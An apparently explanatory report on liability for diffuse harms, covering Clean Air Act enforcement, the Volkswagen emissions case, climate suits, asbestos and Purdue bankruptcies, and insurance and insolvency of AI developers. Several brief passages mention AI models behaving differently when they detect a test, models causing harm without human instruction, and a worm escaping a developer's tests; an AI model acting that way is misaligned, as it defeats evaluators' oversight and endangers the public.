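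About 85% of the benefits came from fewer deaths linked to fine particles, or roughly $7.4 million for each death prevented. The total depends heavily on how deadly the particles are and what value the agency assigns to a life. The EPA was also evaluating its own programme and projecting nine years ahead. But even in its low estimate, the benefits were about three times the costs.

Companies had to make the changes the Act required, and customers probably paid for most of them. The largest share of the cost fell on drivers, who paid more for cars and fuel. Households paid through their electricity bills, especially in states where regulators set prices to cover a power company's expenses. Many of the same people breathed the cleaner air, so most of them probably gained more than they paid.

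Some workers lost earnings when Clean Air Act rules tightened. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013), by the economist Reed Walker, uses records linking workers to their employers to study counties that came under stricter rules after 1990. It compares workers at polluting plants in those counties with workers at similar plants elsewhere and in cleaner industries. Workers at the newly regulated plants lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings in the following years, an average of about 20% of one year's pay each.

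On a wage of $40,000, that is $8,000. Losses varied widely. People who kept their jobs lost very little, while those who lost theirs spent time out of work and then often earned less. Congress had authorised about $250 million over five years to retrain and support these workers, less than a twentieth of the total loss. Walker points out that the one-off loss was small compared with the law's benefits, but the workers who bore it received little of what everyone else gained.

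### The damage that remains

A plant that meets every limit still emits some pollution, and the people who breathe it bear the damage. Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus estimated that damage in dollars in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011). They used a computer model of the country's air to estimate the extra deaths, illness and lost crops caused by one more ton of a pollutant from each of about 10,000 sources. They multiplied the damage per ton by the tons that each industry emitted.

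The damage in 2002 totaled about $184 billion. Coal-fired power plants did the most, about $53 billion, or roughly 2.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated. Households then paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The central estimate of the coal plants' damage was about twice the value they added to the economy, but estimates ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 times that value, depending mainly on assumptions about deaths.

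These figures show that a company can comply fully and still leave patients, their health insurers and Medicare with a large bill. They don't mean that the plants should have closed, because removing another ton of pollution may cost more than the harm that ton would cause.

Under the act, some polluters pay for their emissions, but far less than the damage those emissions cause. Large plants pay their state a permit fee, originally at least $25 a ton, which covers the cost of running the permit programme. Under the 1990 amendments, power stations also need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. They can trade these allowances, most of which the government gave away. The trading programme cut pollution sharply and cheaply, but the owners did not have to pay the public for their remaining emissions.

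### Fines that rise with each violation

Since 2025 the EPA has been able to seek up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. When setting a penalty under the act, judges and the agency must consider the company's size and compliance record, how long the violation lasted, how serious it was, and how much the company saved by breaking the law. In settlements the EPA usually tries to recover those savings and adds an amount based on how serious the violation was.

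Suppose a factory saves $2 million by putting off a filter for two years. The maximum fine would be about $91 million, but the EPA might settle for $3 million, which is the $2 million saved plus $1 million for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory has only a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is $1.5 million, so it still gains by waiting. Even so, Clean Air Act fines are a much stronger threat than OSHA's.

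The EPA also treats repeat offenders more harshly. According to *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation* (2024), plants with severe or repeated violations can become "high priority violators", and a plant can leave violator status only by resolving all its outstanding violations. The paper draws on *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), in which Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used enforcement records from seven heavily polluting industries to model how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls.

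They found that managers at most plants disliked the high-priority label as well as the fines. In their simulation, pollution damage would have been 164% higher if the EPA had collected the same total in fines but ignored each plant's record. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how managers think. Considering a plant's record can reduce pollution because an agency that fines first offenders lightly can keep heavy fines as a threat, and plants can avoid those fines by fixing their problems early.

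Private citizens can also sue a plant for breaking its emission limits, but any fine they win goes mainly to the government, so a woman with asthma would receive nothing for her hospital bills.

### Who received Volkswagen's money

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls on fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the EPA accused the company in September 2015.

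Volkswagen could have faced a civil penalty of up to $37,500 a car, or about $22 billion in total. It paid $1.45 billion in civil penalties, part of which settled customs claims, and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, which together were less than half of what it paid in the case.

| Who received it | Approximate amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Car owners and lessees | $9.5 billion | Buying back or repairing cars, and compensation |
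| Federal government | $4.25 billion | Criminal fine and civil penalties |
| Trusts for states, territories and tribes | $2.9 billion | Replacing old diesel engines, such as those in school buses |
| Electric vehicle projects | $2 billion over ten years | Mainly a charging network owned by a Volkswagen subsidiary |
| Volkswagen's American dealers | $1.2 billion | Lost business |
| State governments | $0.6 billion | Consumer protection claims |
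| People who breathed the exhaust | Nothing directly | |

The payments come to about $20 billion, nearly all of it from Volkswagen's shareholders. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States and cost society about $450 million. Later research found effects on babies and on children with asthma, so that figure may be too low. Still, the trusts alone received more than six times that estimate.

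A company can therefore pay far more than the estimated damage without compensating anyone who was ill. Each Volkswagen owner had a sales contract and a car that had lost value, so the loss was easy to prove. None of the families of the 59 could have shown that Volkswagen's exhaust, rather than another source, caused a particular death. The trusts came closest to paying for the pollution, and they did so by cutting future nitrogen oxide emissions from other vehicles.

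### Neighbours of a single plant

The Clean Air Act's savings clause preserves "any other relief", and neighbours have used it to sue individual plants. In *Bell v. Cheswick Generating Station* (2013), at least 1,500 people living within a mile of a coal-fired power station complained that ash and foul smells were ruining their homes. The plant's owner argued that its federal permit protected it. A federal appeals court disagreed and let the neighbours sue under the law of Pennsylvania, where the plant stood.

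The Iowa Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2014 for people living near a corn-processing plant in Muscatine, and the company later agreed to settle for $45 million. Unlike John Durnell, who lost his Roundup award, these neighbours could sue even though regulators had approved the plant's emissions.

The neighbours had advantages that few victims of air pollution have. The ash came from one plant, they could see it on their windowsills, and their claims were mainly about the use and value of their homes. The EPA estimates that fine particles do most of the harm from air pollution, but these particles are invisible, come from many sources and can travel hundreds of miles.

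When smoke crosses a state border, victims can generally rely on the law of the state it comes from, but not on the law of their own state. North Carolina sued the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over smoke drifting across the border, and in 2009 a judge ordered new controls at four plants in Tennessee and Alabama. An appeals court overturned the order the next year, partly because the plants were operating lawfully under permits from their own states.

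### From power stations to the oil companies

The problem of distance is greatest for greenhouse gases, because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), eight states and New York City asked a court to make five power companies cut their emissions. Together the companies emitted about 650 million tons a year, roughly a tenth of the country's total. The states relied on federal common law, the small body of rules that federal judges have made themselves.

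The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 that the Clean Air Act had replaced any such claim. Congress had left it to the EPA to decide whether and how to limit carbon dioxide, so judges could not decide in its place, even if the agency chose to do nothing. The Court left open whether people could sue under state law. Governments have since tried to, usually seeking money from the companies that sold the fuel.

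Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for part of the cost of wildfires, drought and floods. They allege that the companies knew fossil fuels would change the climate and misled the public about it. Colorado's highest court ruled 5 to 2 in May 2025 that the case could proceed, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026). The companies then appealed to the US Supreme Court.

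The case will matter well beyond Boulder because nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies over climate change since 2017, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Hawaii's highest court has also let one of these suits proceed, while Maryland's highest court and a federal appeals court in New York have held that federal law bars them.

The companies argue that no state may regulate conduct in other states, so one set of federal rules has to govern pollution that crosses borders. They also say that damages for emissions abroad would interfere with foreign policy, and that the Clean Air Act lets states control only the sources within their own borders. Boulder replies that it doesn't want to limit anyone's emissions. Its lawyer told the justices that the suit would make the companies "internalize a portion of the costs of their activities", according to Aspen Public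 Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026).

Much therefore depends on whether paying for damage counts as regulation. If ExxonMobil had to pay for the harm done by each barrel, it would sell fewer barrels or charge more, so a large enough judgment could reduce emissions much as a limit would. Economists recommend liability partly for that reason. But judgments against the Pennsylvania power station could also affect how much it runs, and the savings clause did not stop its neighbours from suing.

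At the hearing on 5 October 2026, Justice Kavanaugh said that four Supreme Court decisions since 1972 had made interstate pollution a matter of federal law, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Justice Kagan asked why the suits against tobacco and opioid companies could go ahead if Boulder's could not. The energy companies' lawyer answered that smokers had been injured more directly, according to Woodruff (2026), *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*. Woodruff thought the conservative majority was broadly sympathetic to the companies, while Common Dreams, which favours Boulder, found that justices on both sides were sceptical of the companies.

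The Court may not settle the question. No jury has heard the case, and several justices doubted that Colorado's ruling was final enough for them to review. Justice Alito has also withdrawn, so the other eight could divide evenly. A dismissal or a tie would let Boulder continue its case without setting a national rule. The Court had not decided by 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) discussed the ruling's possible effects.

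### When the EPA gives up its own finding

In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new cars. This made the companies' argument from the act harder to defend, because Boulder can argue that federal law should not block state claims over emissions that the EPA says it cannot control.

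Federal judges in New York have rejected that argument, relying on the 2011 power company case, in which it made no difference whether the EPA had used its power. But that precedent fits an agency that declines to act better than one that says Congress never gave it the power. The EPA's new position is narrower, though, because it covers vehicles but not power stations or factories. The companies add that the act never lets one state's law control sources in another, regardless of the EPA's position on a particular gas.

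The withdrawal helps Boulder but doesn't decide the case. If the EPA's reading of the act and the companies' argument both prevail, no federal agency will limit greenhouse gases from cars and no city can recover damages for them. Residents would pay through their taxes, insurance premiums and losses.

### Vermont and New York send a bill

Vermont and New York tried to avoid going to court by passing laws that specify who must pay for climate damage. Vermont passed its law in May 2024 and New York followed that December. Both copied the federal Superfund law of 1980, under which companies must pay to clean up toxic waste they dumped, even if dumping it was legal at the time.

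New York's law applied to coal, oil and gas companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. Together they would pay $75 billion over 25 years, each in proportion to its emissions, and the state would not have to prove carelessness. A company responsible for 4% of the covered emissions would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year. The state would spend the money on projects such as storm drains, sewage plants, roads and the electric grid. Vermont's law covers emissions from 1995 and has the state calculate what climate change has cost it instead of fixing the total in advance.

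A charge based on past sales would probably fall more on shareholders than on drivers. ExxonMobil's bill would not rise if it sold another barrel tomorrow, so it would have little reason to raise its price. For the same reason, the law would do little to discourage new emissions, unless companies expected lawmakers to charge for those later too.

On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law barred New York from enforcing its climate superfund law. She found the law almost identical in effect to a lawsuit by New York City that the federal appeals court for the region had rejected in 2021, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). State senator Liz Krueger, one of the law's sponsors, objected that a legislature raising revenue is different from a city suing for damages (WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate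 change law* (2026)), but the judge saw no reason why that difference should matter.

A judge in Manhattan reached the same conclusion on 23 September in a separate case brought by the federal government. New York appealed both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Vermont's law remains in force while a court considers a challenge to it. Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026) counted 13 other states that considered similar laws during the year.

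If New York loses its appeals, its taxpayers will have to pay the money themselves or go without some of the storm drains. The $75 billion comes to $3 billion a year, or about $150 per resident.

### Measuring a developer's share

Climate suits face hard legal questions, but calculating each company's share of emissions is comparatively easy. Carbon dioxide is one of the few cases since DES where a market-share rule makes sense, because one company's tons are interchangeable with another's. Anyone can estimate a fuel company's share from the coal, oil and gas it produced. For the older pollutants, monitors in the chimneys of large power stations record sulphur dioxide emissions, and Muller and his colleagues could estimate the damage a ton from a given place would do.

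Even air pollution gets harder to measure further from a company's own chimneys. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let California require large companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked a rule that would have made them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because companies would have to rely on other people's estimates, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026).

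Most diffuse harm from AI has no unit of measurement comparable to a ton of pollution. Suppose a state finds that 10,000 call-centre workers lost their jobs to AI and that each cost the state $20,000 in benefits and retraining, or $200 million in total. It could divide the bill by revenue, so that a developer with half the market paid $100 million. But one developer's model may have replaced most of the workers while a rival's mainly helped nurses write up their notes. Computing power and the number of words a model produces are easy to count, but neither measures the harm the model causes.

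The state would also have to know how many jobs would have been lost without AI. Researchers can compare deaths in more and less polluted cities over decades, but a similar comparison is hard for AI because developers have sold capable chatbots for only a few years, and almost everywhere at once. The harm from false election information is even harder to measure, because there is no agreement on how to count the votes it changed or what a changed vote is worth.

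A levy based on revenue could still raise money for displaced workers, and lawmakers may decide this is fair. But like any flat levy, it would not reward a developer for doing less harm, whereas a factory can avoid Clean Air Act penalties by installing filters.

Better records could narrow the gap. A law could require developers to report, by occupation, how many tasks their models complete without a person, or to put a detectable mark in the text and images their models produce. These records would show each developer's share of the activity, and researchers could then look for the damage it does. The Volkswagen case is a reason to check the reports against ordinary use, since AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

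The law may be less of an obstacle for AI than for carbon dioxide, because the judges who struck down New York's act relied on a federal statute that already governs air pollution, and no such statute governs AI models. The lack of a statute also helps the nonprofits that call frontier development a public nuisance, though developers could still argue, as the oil companies did, that one state should not set policy for the whole country. If Congress gave an agency the power to limit AI models, the reasoning in the 2011 power company case could end nuisance claims under federal common law, even if the agency never used its power. Whether state claims survived would depend largely on the new statute's savings clause.

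One diffuse harm from an AI company, air pollution, can already be measured in tons. On 19 October 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi refused the government's request to dismiss a Clean Air Act suit against xAI by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and others. The plaintiffs allege that xAI ran gas turbines at a data centre without the required permits, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026). If they win, the court can order xAI to get permits and pay a fine, but not to compensate the neighbours.

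## What happens when the loss is larger than the firm can pay

xAI is rich enough to pay a fine over a few gas turbines, but a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage could exceed the value of everything a developer owns. No legislature has adopted Weil's plan to charge in advance for damage a developer couldn't pay for, or Friedman's plan to bill rival developers for it, so the victims of an insolvent developer would end up in bankruptcy court. Most of what those courts know about mass injuries comes from asbestos cases.

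### Asbestos and the Manville trust

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers sold asbestos to insulate ships, boilers and buildings. Its fibres scar the lungs and cause mesothelioma, a cancer that often appears 30 or 40 years after exposure and usually kills within two years of diagnosis. Workers' compensation laws barred most sick workers from suing their employers, so they sued the manufacturers. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, brought a case that set a precedent for later suits. In 1973, after his death, a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79,000 and held Johns-Manville and other makers strictly liable for failing to warn him.

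By August 1982 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. It estimated the eventual cost at around $2 billion, against net assets of about $1.1 billion. The company could still pay its ordinary bills, but it filed for bankruptcy before the judgments arrived. The filing halted every lawsuit against it. The trust that took over the claims did not start paying until late 1988, by which time most people who had mesothelioma when the company filed had died.

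The trust received insurance money, bonds and a large stake in the reorganised company, which went on making building materials without asbestos. In return, the court ordered all present and future victims to claim from the trust instead of suing the company.

At first the trust paid claims in full, and it almost ran out of money within two years. Its planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but it has now received roughly a million. A judge stopped the payments in 1990. Since 1995 the trust has paid everyone the same percentage of their claim's value, so that some money remains for people who fall ill later. The percentage began at 10% and has been about 5% in recent years. The trust values a typical mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so at 5.1% the patient's family receives $17,850. At that rate, the machinist with the insulin overdose would get $51,000 for his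 $1 million injury.

Most asbestos victims had worked with several companies' products and could collect from more than one. Dozens of bankrupt companies set up similar trusts, and RAND Corporation researchers found in 2010 that the median trust paid 25% of a claim's value. As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with a smaller part in the harm. By 2002 about 730,000 people had sued at least 8,400 companies. Victims of an insolvent AI developer would also look for a richer company to sue, such as the cloud company that hosted the model or a large deployer, though they would probably have to prove it had been careless.

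An earlier RAND study estimated that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion on asbestos claims by 2002. Of that, 31% went to defence costs and 27% to the claimants' lawyers and legal expenses. The claimants received the other 42%, or about $29 billion.

### The money that left Purdue

Johns-Manville still owned its factories when it filed for bankruptcy, but the Sackler family had taken most of the money out of their company, Purdue Pharma, before it filed. They withdrew about $11 billion between 2008 and 2016, part of which went to taxes, and Purdue's assets fell by about three-quarters. The withdrawals sped up after the 2007 guilty pleas over OxyContin, when the family had good reason to expect more lawsuits.

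Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A bankruptcy court can recover money that a company gave away while insolvent or to cheat its creditors, but usually only if the money left within the previous two to six years. Much of the $11 billion had left earlier, and some was in trusts abroad.

The Sacklers offered to return up to $6 billion in instalments if the court ended all opioid claims against them, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal. Individual victims would have received between $3,500 and $48,000. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5 to 4. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the family wanted the protection of bankruptcy without turning over all their assets. Congress had allowed courts to protect people other than the bankrupt company only in asbestos cases, under a 1994 law modelled on the Manville trust. Justice Kavanaugh warned in dissent that if claims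 against the family could continue, there might be no settlement and victims could end up with nothing.

A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025, under which the Sacklers will pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore got creditors a little more money and preserved the right of those who reject the deal to sue the Sacklers, but it delayed the settlement by another year and a half. Individual victims will share about $865 million, and most of the rest will go to governments, as in the other opioid settlements.

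Purdue's history is a reason to watch what a developer pays its owners. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares when the company went public in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, they received about $1.9 billion. That money came from new investors, so the sale took nothing out of Anthropic, as dividends or share buybacks would. Bank regulators restrict such payments when a bank's capital runs low, but no comparable rule applies to AI developers.

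A rich parent company might also try to leave its debts with a poor subsidiary. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, facing about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, moved them into a new subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because the parent had promised the subsidiary up to about $61 billion, so the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Two later attempts also failed. A developer that built its riskiest models in a subsidiary and promised it no money might have more success. The Future of Life Institute's bill would prevent this by making a parent liable if it manages the subsidiary's AI work from day to day.

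### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the registration statement for its initial public offering. The company told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient" (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The dangers it described include criminals using its models for cyberattacks and models causing harm without human instruction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

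Companies make such statements partly to protect themselves, because shareholders find it hard to sue over a loss they were warned about. Anthropic was not estimating how likely a catastrophe is, but its view of insurers agrees with Trout's. Trout thinks one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover.

Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Developers commonly indemnify their business customers against copyright suits. If Anthropic's indemnities cover only those suits, they would not help an injured patient. If they also cover injuries, they would help a deployer like the home-care company pay the patient's claim. If the developer went bankrupt, though, customers with indemnities would compete with injured people for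 its assets.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is an example of a developer paying a large bill. Sellers reported that insurance did not cover all of it. The insurers' share is unclear, but Anthropic had plenty of money for the rest. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. A judge gave final approval in July, and in November authors began to receive about 70% of their awards, with the rest due early in 2027 (Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026)).

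The authors' lawyers received about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is less than 7% of the fund, whereas claimants' lawyers and expenses took 27% of asbestos spending. The copyright case was much easier to administer because the same company had copied every book and nobody had to study medical histories. A deal over chatbot injuries would probably look more like the Vioxx settlement, in which lawyers could take up to 32%.

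### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI under policies that were not written for it. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so a company may be covered even though nobody priced the risk. National Law Review notes that cyberattacks began the same way. Insurers found that ordinary policies covered them, wrote exclusions and later sold separate cyber policies. They are now drafting broad AI exclusions and selling policies specifically for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to a business's general liability policy that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

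If the home-care company's insurer had added that exclusion at the last renewal, it would owe nothing towards the machinist's $1 million award. If the company had only $150,000 in the bank, it would go bankrupt and he would lose $850,000, even though neither the law of negligence nor the company's level of care had changed.

A general liability policy usually covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the victim sues decades later. Insurers started to exclude asbestos in the 1980s, but asbestos companies collected on policies from the 1950s long after that. A deployer may therefore be covered if its chatbot injured someone in 2025, but not if it causes the same injury in 2027.

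New AI insurance policies cover part of the shortfall. Early ones have offered limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which is ample for one insulin overdose but far too little for a developer facing thousands of claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 60 claims of $5 million each.

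After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress brought them back in 2002 by agreeing that taxpayers would share very large losses. The programme pays nothing above $100 billion a year and applies only to attacks that the government certifies as terrorism. It might help insured businesses if a terrorist used an AI model to attack a power grid, but it would almost certainly not cover damage from a worm that escaped during a developer's own tests.

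### Losses of $1 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion

How much victims could collect depends mainly on the developer's assets, which are much smaller than its stock market value. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, but that value would collapse if a disaster drove customers away. Earlier examples assumed that a developer worth $500 billion could pay out all of it, but a real company with that market value might have far less to pay.

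Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Its share offering raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company, Infobae reported, and WGCU put its planned private share sales at $26 billion. Together these come to roughly $250 billion, before subtracting fees and Anthropic's spending since June.

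But Anthropic has promised much of this money to others. It owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal count that thezvi quotes. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts all its cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion. A bankrupt developer could abandon such contracts, and the cloud companies could then claim damages. An injured person has no priority over them, so all would receive the same share of what they are owed.

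In a hypothetical bankruptcy, a developer has $250 billion in cash. It abandons $450 billion of cloud contracts, and the cloud companies resell half of that capacity and claim the other $225 billion. If its victims have won $1 trillion in damages, claims total $1.225 trillion and each creditor collects about 20 cents on the dollar. Without the cloud companies' claims, the victims would have collected 25 cents, so those contracts cost them about $46 billion.

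The table compares this developer with the $5 billion one from Ramakrishnan's example. It assumes a court has ordered the developer to pay for the whole loss, and it leaves out insurance, legal costs and the smaller developer's other debts.

| Loss | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $250 billion | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Pays in full | Pays in full | Nobody, unless the developer has already spent the money |
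| $100 billion | Pays 5% | Pays in full if it stays in business, or about 77% if it goes bankrupt | Health and property insurers, then victims, with some help from public programmes |
| $1 trillion | Pays 0.5% | Pays about 20% | Victims, insurers and taxpayers, in proportions that Congress would largely decide |

Who pays for a $1 billion loss depends almost entirely on the liability rule. The loss is a third less than Anthropic's copyright settlement, so the developer's shareholders pay if the victims win. If the victims lose because they cannot prove carelessness, or because a safe harbour like the one in Illinois SB 3444 protects the developer, they and their insurers pay.

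At $100 billion, it matters more who the developer is. Alphabet, which owns Google, earns more than $100 billion a year and could pay the bill in instalments. BP survived damages on this scale. Its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost it about $65 billion before tax, spread over many years. Federal law limited its liability for most economic losses to $75 million, but BP gave up that protection under heavy political pressure and sold assets to raise the money. BP could still sell its oil, but customers might stop buying a model that had just shut down hospitals. A developer that lost them could fail even with $250 billion in the bank.

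OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has not yet listed its shares and does not have to publish full accounts. The Paypers reported that the company hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but that figure is a poor guide to how much cash it would have left after a disaster.

If the loss were $1 trillion, even the larger developer would leave about $800 billion unpaid. American property and liability insurers together hold roughly $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, and many of their policies would exclude this loss. AI developers have no industry pool like the one for nuclear reactors to pay the first $15 billion. If taxpayers covered the whole shortfall, the cost would be about $2,300 per American.

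Congress has helped some victims quickly and others not at all. Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, it passed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and set up a fund for the victims. Taxpayers paid about $7 billion to the families of nearly 2,900 people who died and to about 2,700 who were injured. Asbestos has killed far more Americans, but in 2006 the Senate blocked a $140 billion fund that companies and insurers would have paid for. Congress would probably do more for victims of a sudden, televised AI disaster than for people whom chatbots had harmed one at a time over several years.

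A developer can also lose much more than its victims can collect. Anthropic's shareholders had about $1.3 trillion at stake on the first day of trading, roughly five times the cash that victims of a catastrophe could have reached. That gives its managers much more reason to avoid a catastrophe than Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer has. However, customers and regulators would destroy a good part of that value after a catastrophe even if no court held the company liable, so liability provides only part of the incentive.

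A bankruptcy court could also transfer ownership of the company to a trust for the victims. Most of the Manville trust's wealth eventually came from its shares in Manville, which it sold when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001 for about $2 billion. A court could do the same with a failed AI developer if its models still had paying customers. The trust would then own the model that had injured the victims, and could pay them more only if sales of the model grew.
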